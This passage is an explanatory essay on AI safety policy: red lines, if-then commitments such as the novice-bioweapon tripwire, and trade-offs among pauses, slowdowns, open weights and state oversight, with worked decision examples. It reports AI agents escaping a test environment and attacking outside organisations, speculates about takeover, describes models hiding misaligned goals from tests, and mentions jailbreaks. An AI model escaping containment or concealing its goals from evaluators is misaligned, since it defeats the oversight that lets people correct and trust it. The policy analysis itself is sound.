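# Trade-offs in AI safety policy and the writing of red lines before a crisis

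## What is a red line in AI policy, and who draws one?

A red line in AI policy is a limit that somebody states in advance, along with what will happen if AI systems or their users reach it. Some red lines are flat bans, such as a state's declaration that it will never let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Others apply only if a condition is met. For example, a company may promise that if one of its models becomes able to guide a novice to a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until certain protections are ready. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because developers cannot reliably predict what the next one will be able to do.

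### The risks

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, warned in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* that such systems could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse them. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help, adds to this worry. Painter (2025) explained in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that once AI agents do the research, a developer can hardly put an upper bound on what its systems will be capable of. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

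Misuse means people using AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biological attacks.

Concentration of power means a few people, companies or states gaining lasting dominance through AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a version of this worry about safety policy, asking whether the AI industry should set its own speed limit when the executive proposing one runs the leading company.

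AI may also make conflict between states more likely or more deadly. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that current wars had become testing grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that bringing AI into the command of nuclear weapons would invite catastrophe (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The last risk is delayed benefits, because a red line that stops a dangerous model also stops whatever good the model would have done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), this risk is personal for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

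Written policies cover this list unevenly. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, dealt with catastrophes that an AI model causes directly, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not cover slower social processes, such as a gradual concentration of power.

### Prohibitions and if-then commitments

People use "red line" in two ways that are not quite compatible. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, reserves the term for prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Painter describes what AI companies have adopted as "conditional redlines". Both are limits set in advance, but they differ in what must be true before anyone has to act.

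"No AI control of nuclear weapons," a principle the American and Chinese heads of state agreed on in 2024, is a prohibition. It covers all AI systems regardless of ability, so nobody has to measure a system's abilities to apply it. Inspectors would only need to find out who or what makes the launch decision, though that would be hard because states are so secretive about it.

Prohibitions can aim at what people do with AI or at what AI systems do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, illustrates the difference with surveillance. A law may restrict how people use AI to analyse video, and a separate rule may forbid an AI agent to spy on anyone through a webcam, even to help with a legitimate request. Authorities normally enforce the first kind of rule by punishing offenders. For the second kind, Russell and colleagues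 also wanted design requirements that apply before release, at least where the harm would be severe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the strongest reason for this, which is that fines and prison terms come too late if a system's behaviour leads to an irreversible loss of control.

An if-then commitment is a conditional red line of the form "if an AI model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, or development or release stops". It restricts nothing until some model can do X. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model less dangerous, such as securing it against theft or training it to refuse harmful requests.

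The line between flat bans and if-then commitments is less firm than the definitions suggest. The Global Call includes among its sample prohibitions a ban on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. But a model with enough biological knowledge to help a weapon-maker may also help a vaccine laboratory, and a developer will want to release it if it reliably refuses to help the weapon-maker. Allowing release on that condition turns the ban into an if-then commitment. The campaign's organisers seem to accept this, since they count the companies' conditional policies as red lines already in operation. Flat bans probably suit cases where no safeguard would be enough, while conditions suit abilities that do good as well as harm.

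### The novice and the biological weapon

The novice example comes up often in this field and shows how the parts of an if-then commitment fit together. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) works through it in the most detail.

A commitment of this kind needs a tripwire, an observable fact, usually an AI capability, that triggers it. Karnofsky's tripwire is the ability to give a malicious person enough back-and-forth advice that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The test is how far an unskilled person gets with the model's help, so a model that only recites facts about pathogens has not reached the tripwire.

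A developer whose model reaches the tripwire needs two safeguards, one against misuse and one against theft. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model, can remove the refusals altogether. Under Karnofsky's commitment, a developer may therefore release such a model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

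To judge whether a model has reached a tripwire, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. The ideal test would give two groups of capable people with no relevant training the same basic equipment, give one group the model as well, and see which could build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators could set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but these are slow and expensive. Mostly, they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering these questions is much easier than coaching a novice through the real work, so a model that does badly on them is very likely far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the developer introduces the safeguards when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has reached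 it.

Most policies have more than one level of response, and an escalation condition is a written condition for moving from one level to a stronger one. In Painter's account, the move depends on what the model can do, not on a date. A model that could guide the novice would call for reliable refusals and for security good enough to prevent theft of the weights. If a later model could automate AI research itself, the developer might need security that can withstand a hostile state, or else solid arguments that the model is under control, which Painter thought might not be technically possible yet.

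This last feature matters because people disagree widely about timelines, meaning when AI will reach a given level of ability. Someone who expects the novice's helper next year and someone who never expects it can sign the same commitment. Painter's argument that sceptics have no cause for complaint, since the policy will never require anything of them if they are right, seems slightly overstated. By his own account, such policies lead companies to hire security and safety staff well before any tripwire is reached, and one small developer told him that meeting the security requirements might take its entire team of thirty off research. This early burden is still far smaller than that of an immediate halt.

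### Who draws the lines

Companies write most of the if-then commitments. For example, OpenAI has promised to stop developing any model above its "critical" level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards, as the Global Call's organisers point out.

Governments can ban uses of AI by law, as the European Union's AI Act does with public social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour.

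Coalitions also draw red lines. In 2024, scientists from several countries met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called for restrictions on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human oversight.

Employees also draw red lines. In early 2026, more than a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to uphold the limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to drop from a US military contract.

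The power to enforce these lines varies a great deal. A legislature can fine offenders, but a company can usually rewrite its own policy, and an employee has little leverage beyond refusing to work. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns in September 2026. A resignation like that enforces a red line only if the employee had said beforehand where the line was.

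### From 2023 to 2026

METR's staff and advisers developed the idea of conditional company policies in early 2023. That September, Anthropic published what it describes as the first such policy from a major AI company, promising to pause development if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies within months.

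In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East jointly pledged to publish thresholds at which the risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The pledges were voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces later laws in California, New York and the EU partly to company policies.

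The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, was an attempt to have states rather than companies draw the lines. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent people, asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments have moved more slowly. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a decision to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Days later, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A framework finished at his deadline would arrive almost a year after the date the signatories requested.

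In February 2026 Anthropic, which had gone first, rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said that one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted from TIME in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's list of versions (2026) shows four more revisions by July.

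In September 2026 Amodei argued that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Later that month President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei still rejected a halt to AI development as a whole, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He described Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps towards the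 legislation he wanted.

So within ten months one company gave up a written promise to pause and then paused its releases voluntarily. If its leaders can stop when they see cause, why have a conditional policy with tripwires and tests? And if a company can rewrite its promise as it nears the red line, can anyone make such a policy a credible commitment, one that others believe because breaking it would leave the company worse off than keeping it?

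## Why does a policy that lowers one AI risk tend to raise another?

When Anthropic paused the release of its new models, it made their misuse less likely but also gave its rivals a chance to catch up. Other fields face similar trade-offs. Doctors have long weighed a treatment's benefits against its side effects, and by the early 1980s policy analysts were studying the same problem in safety regulation.

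### Target risks and countervailing risks

*Risk versus Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects cases in which American health and environmental rules created new dangers. Bans on hazardous chemicals, for instance, led to the use of even riskier substitutes. The danger a regulator sets out to reduce is the target risk, and any danger that grows as a result is a countervailing risk.

Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, used car airbags as an example. By the US government's count, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Regulators could allow weaker airbags, which would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Or engineers could develop a "smart" airbag that did better on both counts. Wiener pictured the choice as a curve, the risk protection frontier, which marks the best combinations of protection a society can achieve with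 its present means. Weakening the airbags moves society along the curve, while inventing a better airbag pushes the curve outwards. A badly designed rule leaves society short of the curve, where it could have more of both kinds of protection for the same money.

Wiener partly blamed overlooked side effects on how governments divide responsibility. An agency in charge of one hazard rarely has to answer for the hazards it creates elsewhere. An AI company could have the same problem if its safety policy leaves out the gradual concentration of power, as Anthropic's did in 2023. Wiener still thought that three decades of regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm.

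The precautionary principle holds that regulators should always err on the side of safety. In its strict form, it requires anyone proposing a risky activity to prove it safe first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strict form leads "in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid them all. Such a regulator could not allow a powerful new AI model, because it might escape control, and could not ban it either, because a ban might deny patients a cure or leave a hostile state in the lead.

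Sunstein thinks people who find the principle helpful are looking at only some of the risks, because they mind losses more than missed gains and worry about whatever dangers come easily to mind. But his argument does not apply to every kind of caution. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he distinguished the strict form of the principle from a weaker one, which concerns threats of serious or irreversible damage and does not shift the burden of proof. Under the weaker form, a government may act against a grave danger before anyone has proved it, and most advocates of slowing AI need only this form to make their case.

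Many of the trade-offs in AI policy are between what Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, called control and distribution in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). People who fear misuse or loss of control want to restrict who can build and use powerful AI, while people who fear concentrated power want to spread it widely.

### Six policies and their side effects

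A company or country that slows down alone gives its researchers more time to find the faults in one model before they build a stronger one, but its rivals carry on. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, said that a developer that is ahead can spend its lead on safety work, which he called "burning a lead". This gives the developer only as many months as it was ahead. If it waits longer, its rivals overtake it, and the most advanced AI will belong to someone less willing to wait. Between countries, the fear is that this someone will be an authoritarian government. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this objection.

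An international pause deals with the rivals by stopping everyone at once, but then somebody has to check that they have stopped. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Research into more efficient algorithms is much harder to detect, and Carlsmith thought the surveillance needed to rule it out everywhere would itself be frightening.

A pause could also make the race worse. In the Windows on Theory essay, Barak pointed out that companies forbidden to train new models but free to sell old ones might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. Countries might rush their research up to whatever threshold the negotiators chose. A pause might also lock in the position of today's leaders, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for states that had already tested a bomb. During the pause, people would also keep dying of diseases that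 better AI might have cured.

A single national project would merge a country's leading developers, somewhat as the Manhattan Project brought together American work on the atomic bomb. The companies would stop racing one another, and there would be one set of model weights to guard instead of several. But whoever directed the project would control the most powerful AI in the country, and perhaps in the world.

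It would also be a single point of failure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this worry about all policies that confine powerful AI to a few hands in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. If the project's weights leaked or its safety methods failed, society would have few other defences ready, and few outside researchers would know the models well enough to help. Rival states might also feel threatened. In Barak's scenario, the US government responds to a terrorist attack by confining the best models to the laboratories and the security agencies. China then starts a secret programme of its own, and the two sides grow more afraid of each other until one is tempted to strike first.

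Publishing a model's weights has roughly the opposite effects. Anyone with enough computing power can run, study and adapt the model, so no company or government controls access. But the developer cannot take the weights back, and a user can remove the trained refusals, as a thief could.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described a public dispute over this trade-off. On 24 July 2026, 235 companies, including Microsoft, published a letter defending open weights. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments overtaking the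 United States. He wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights.

The next day 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI later signed the open-weights letter, and its chief scientist signed the one on pacing. The two positions are compatible, since a government could limit automated research at the frontier and leave weaker models open. But if an open model were good enough to do AI research by itself, the limit would be very hard to enforce.

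Open weights probably help defenders more in some fields and attackers more in others. A software company can use a strong model to find and patch holes in its own code before criminals exploit them, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made this contrast in a 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion and suggested that better AI might favour the attacker in virology.

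Strict secrecy and security make it harder for criminals and foreign spies to steal a model or learn how to build one. They also leave fewer people able to notice when something is wrong. Barak argued that closed settings let failures go unnoticed that millions of users might have spotted. Secrecy also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. According to Fist and Khan, AI companies seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay could mean a far larger difference in ability, and so in power.

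The last policy gives the state the power to block models, which takes the decision away from companies that profit from release. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. But officials can misjudge a model or use the power for other ends. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns without defining them.

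Amodei wants the government to have a blocking power, with a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubted that any process could avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor. Lifland still preferred a government that sometimes errs to companies that judge their own products.

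### Which side effects could better design remove?

A side effect follows from the policy itself when the same step produces both the benefit and the harm. Publishing a model's weights, for example, spreads power by letting anyone use the model, including terrorists. A side effect comes from poor implementation when a government or company could have had the same protection without the harm or, in Wiener's terms, when it has stopped short of the frontier.

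| Policy | Risk it lowers | Risk it raises by its nature | Risk that poor implementation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company or country slows down | Loss of control over its own models | Less cautious rivals or authoritarian states take the lead | The developer wastes the extra time |
| International pause | Loss of control through racing | Benefits arrive later; inspectors gain intrusive powers | Developers race up to the threshold; nobody has agreed how the pause ends |
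| Single national project | Racing at home; theft of weights | A few people control the strongest AI | Courts and legislators cannot oversee it |
| Open weights | Concentration of power; undetected faults | Misuse that nobody can stop by recalling the model | The developer publishes before testing for dangerous abilities |
| Strict secrecy and security | Theft and misuse | Insiders gain power over outsiders | The company hides safety problems along with its weights |
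| State power to block models | Release of dangerous models for profit | Officials can block good models or favour allies | Officials act on vague or secret grounds |

Better design would probably improve secrecy policies the most. A company can guard its weights closely and still let independent evaluators see how it trains and tests its models. Better design could also considerably improve state blocking, if the law required officials to give reasons and allowed companies to appeal.

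Some slowdowns also do less harm than others. Fist and Khan criticised a proposal to ban AI data centres, which would hold back dangerous research but also deprive the rest of the economy of computing power. They would limit only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and encourage companies to move the staff and chips to defensive work and useful applications. Even this would stop some valuable research.

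New technology could also make these trade-offs less severe. Inspectors checking compliance with an international pause will always need some access, but they might need less if chips could report how much computing they had done without revealing what it was for.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith weighed these costs more fully than most supporters of a slowdown do. His case for slowing down is that safety research takes time, and researchers need to learn how to make each generation of AI systems safe before anyone builds it. If humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, he argued, then refusing ever to slow down is a plan "to die" in those scenarios. He wanted companies and governments at least to "build the brakes", so that they could slow down if the evidence got worse.

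People often reply that competition makes this hopeless, because each country gains by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith answered with an example in which the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should rush too, since coming first lowers the risk and leaves it in a stronger position afterwards.

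The answer changes if the rival holds back. If extinction is worth 0 and sole leadership of a surviving world is worth 1, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a world in which the two countries share power. Holding back is therefore better if that shared world is worth more than about 56 per cent of sole leadership.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. It is stable for both sides to race or for both to wait, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Politicians who insist that China will never cooperate may therefore help make it true. Carlsmith admitted that the comparison fails if one government does not believe in the danger, because that government will race whatever the other does.

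He then asked how long a delay would be worth having if everyone did stop. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war, at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both the deaths and the other risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile if safety research during that year cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to people who care most about humanity's long-term future, and the higher one to those who care most about people alive now.

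Carlsmith thought that researchers could easily manage this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used a much higher yearly risk of death, 2.5 per cent, and concluded that people alive today should accept a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith's figure for deaths is easy to check, but the conclusion depends heavily on his estimate of how fast safety research would reduce the danger, which he acknowledged is an intuition.

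In practice, a pause would also become less effective over time. Carlsmith cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working on them, or faster if AI systems did the research. Carlsmith concluded that limits on computing power could support a pause of a few years but probably not one of several decades. He also expected the early years to be the most valuable for safety research.

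Ending an international pause safely would be hard too. A national regulator can study a company's trade secrets and approve its next model without passing those secrets to competitors. But the United States would be reluctant to show them to an international body with Chinese staff, and China would have the same worry about American staff.

Carlsmith conceded several drawbacks and worried most about concentration of power, especially if one country used AI to gain military dominance and then imposed restraint on the rest. He thought ordinary domestic regulation had less of this problem, since the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. He also criticised others in AI safety for refusing to admit that a slowdown might help authoritarian states.

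He wrote that the available kinds of restraint could come to do more harm than good even while a significant risk of losing control remained. By his reasoning, this would happen if safety research stalled, so that each further year of restraint added more danger than it removed. It could also happen if projects outside the agreement were catching up, in which case he thought it might make sense to change the safety standards. He therefore objected to advocates who would keep a pause in place until someone had formally proved AI safe, or who would want a pause even if the risk were 1 per cent or less.

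### Can one country slow down for long enough?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want AI development to slow. They disagree about how much time is needed and whether the United States can get it without China.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he argued, so an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. By November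 he was writing that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

Lifland took Amodei to mean that a mainly domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei had not quite said so. The AI Futures Project believes that getting the risk very low would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under his plan, the United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

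Lifland's group also estimated the effect of one of Amodei's proposals for legislation, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. On generous assumptions, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though the group stressed that these figures are very uncertain. Amodei proposed the wait as one measure among several, and a regulator could lengthen it. But if safety research needs many more years, this measure would provide only a small part of that time.

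Amodei and Lifland disagree less than they seem to. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, and Lifland also has a plan for staying ahead of it. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe, and neither side has strong evidence about that. If it takes a year or two, the United States might have enough time within its lead over China, but if it takes ten years, no purely domestic policy will be enough.

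They also differ on how to approach China. Lifland would begin with a gesture that requires a sacrifice, whereas Amodei would negotiate while denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry reacted angrily to his September essay. But an angry statement is weak evidence about what a government would sign, and by November Amodei was welcoming a new hotline between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

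The danger of a slowdown also depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in order to shape the rules and norms that govern AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but called the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If a small advantage would not lead to domination, slowing down alone would be less dangerous than Amodei fears.

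### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor weigh the same trade-offs differently because they expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, with people still in charge of important decisions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they called catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero. They were more worried about people and organisations using AI to increase inequality, spy on citizens or weaken democracy.

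On this view, licences for powerful models and bans on open weights are a bad trade-off, because they concentrate power, which is a real danger, to guard against a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to limit harm when something goes wrong. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on email filters than on the model's refusals. To prevent biological attacks, they would control access to dangerous materials and equipment.

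They also doubted that compromise would work, because a measure that helps in one possible future can do harm in another. More competition and open models would spread power if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommended pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course. They urged governments to start at once on measures that would help in either case, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

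They were confident partly because they believed a badly behaved system would fail in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. The July 2026 incident only partly supports this belief. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during testing, before release, but they attacked real organisations while doing so.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, later called the view correct "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 he wrote that even if AI did every well-defined task in a job, people would still have to do the work between tasks, which would help them stay in control. A closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, could end that control. He thought this loop was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. Amodei wants to prevent the same loop, so a limit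 on it might win support from people who disagree about almost everything else.

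## Can any policy or mix of policies avoid the trade-offs?

A limit on automated AI research might win wide support, but even its strongest advocates do not call it safe. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's detailed plan for such a limit from July 2026, is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". Under the plan, called Plan A, the United States and China would ban runaway automated research, inspect each other's data centres and put off superintelligence until 2040. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks every alternative is worse, but he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted the plan, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded the same month.

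### The least bad plan

Some writers on AI safety argue that any plan with a significant risk of human extinction is a bad plan, that every feasible plan carries such a risk, and that the task is therefore to choose the least bad feasible plan.

The premise that a significant risk of extinction makes a plan bad is a value judgement. Few people would reject it outright, but people disagree about what counts as significant. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may accept a 1 per cent risk that someone else would refuse.

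The premise that every feasible plan carries such a risk rests partly on evidence and partly on forecasts. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, which is good evidence that today's safety methods sometimes fail. How often such methods will fail in much stronger systems is a matter of judgement, and so is which plans count as feasible. People who expect superintelligence within about four years usually assume that today's leaders will make the main decisions, which rules out plans that need more trusting governments. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at only 5 to 20 per cent. But feasibility can change within months. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its written pledge to pause, yet by the end of November it was pausing releases.

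The argument does not justify fatalism, even if it is sound. Some policies can be much better than others even if every feasible policy carries serious risk and none is best in every situation. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) compared five plans and estimated the risk of an AI takeover under each. His estimates run from 7 per cent for the most ambitious plan to 75 per cent for a world in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These are one person's guesses, but on them every plan carries serious risk and the worst is about ten times as dangerous as the best.

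The plan with the lowest risk may be the wrong one to work on. If that ambitious plan is very unlikely to happen, a small improvement to a likelier one may save more lives. Greenblatt advised people to concentrate on two of the riskier plans, which rely heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

### A worked example

This table shows how a policy can be best in one situation and worst in another. Its numbers, invented for illustration, are the percentage risk of catastrophe under three policies in three situations. Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

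| Policy | Alignment hard, deal possible | Alignment hard, no deal possible | Alignment easy, aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated pause | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Lone slowdown | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Keeping the lead | 45 | 35 | 10 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in every situation and better in at least one. Nobody should choose a dominated policy, whatever they believe about the future. But each policy in the table is best in one situation, so none dominates another, and ruling any of them out requires a view about which situation is likely.

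If the three situations are equally likely, the negotiated pause has a slightly lower average risk (25 per cent) than the lone slowdown (26.7 per cent) or keeping the lead (30 per cent).

A government that refuses to guess at probabilities could instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the risk a government ran minus the lowest risk it could have run in that situation. A government that pauses has no regret if a deal is possible, 10 points if it is not, and 15 if alignment turns out to be easy. The largest possible regret is 20 points for the lone slowdown and 35 for keeping the lead, so a government using this rule would also choose the pause.

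Another cautious rule leads to a different choice, so caution alone does not settle the matter. A government that cares only about the worst case would choose the lone slowdown, because its risk never exceeds 30 per cent, while the risk under the pause can reach 40 per cent.

Beliefs about the situation matter even more. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.2 to each situation where alignment is hard and 0.6 to the one where it is easy and the rival is aggressive. The pause still averages 25 per cent, but keeping the lead now averages only 22. If the two hard situations are equally likely, keeping the lead beats the pause whenever the chance that alignment is easy exceeds one half, so two people who agree on every number in the table could still recommend opposite policies.

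### What better information is worth

Instead of settling on one policy, a government could wait for a signpost, an observation chosen in advance to show which situation it is in. If the signpost were always right and came early enough, the government could pause when a deal was possible, slow down alone when it was not, and keep the lead when alignment was easy. With the situations weighted equally, the average risk would fall to 16.7 per cent, which is a third less than under the best fixed policy but still about one in six.

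A less reliable signpost reduces risk by less. If it is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise points to one of the other two situations with equal chance, a government that always follows it runs an average risk of 19.8 per cent. At 60 per cent reliability the average risk is 23 per cent, and if reliability is below about 47 per cent, the government would do better to ignore the signpost and pause.

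Errors can be worse when they all point the same way. Suppose the signpost is always right when alignment is easy, but half the time when alignment is hard it indicates that alignment is easy. The average risk is then 23.3 per cent, and four-fifths of the gain is lost. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, the risk would be 21.9 per cent. The one-sided errors raise the risk more because they make the government race for the lead when it could have had a deal, which is the mistake that adds the most risk in the table.

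Tests of AI systems may well err in this direction. Kokotajlo argued that a capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide them until it no longer needed to. Developers would then see good test results whether alignment was easy or dangerously hard.

The example also assumes that a government can change policy whenever it likes. But a rival that has been denied advanced chips for three years may refuse to sign any agreement, and a country that has paused for three years may have lost its lead.

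### Pursuing several plans at once

With a portfolio, different groups would pursue different plans, so that if one failed the others might still work. This approach would not need a signpost. It is a good way to deal with the risk in plans that depend on many steps. A plan that needs eight independent steps to succeed, each with a 90 per cent chance, has only a 43 per cent chance of working. If three independent plans each have a 50 per cent chance of working, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will.

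Real plans are seldom independent. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could both end negotiations with China and cut off the supply of chips. Plans can also undermine each other. If the United States negotiated a pause while racing to extend its lead, Beijing might reasonably conclude that the talks were a trick.

The figures in the table show roughly how much a mix could help or hurt. Suppose a government put 70 per cent of its effort into the pause and 30 per cent into keeping the lead, and the risks blended in the same proportions. Its largest possible regret would fall from 15 points to 10.5. Its average risk would rise from 25 per cent to 26.5, a small increase in return for protection against being badly wrong. But if the two efforts interfered with each other enough to add 5 points in every situation, the average risk would be 31.5 per cent, higher than for any of the three policies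 alone, and the largest regret would be 15.5 points, slightly above the original 15.

Preparing several plans causes less conflict than carrying them all out. Engineers can design equipment to verify compliance with a future treaty while others protect model weights from theft, and neither project interferes with the other. But a government eventually has to decide whether to sign the treaty.

### A mix designed to cancel its own side effects

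Plan A is meant to avoid such conflicts by combining measures that offset one another's side effects. The pause would give researchers more time to work on safety. Since a pause could leave power with whoever was ahead, companies would have to publish how they train their frontier models so that others could catch up. They would still keep customers' conversations private.

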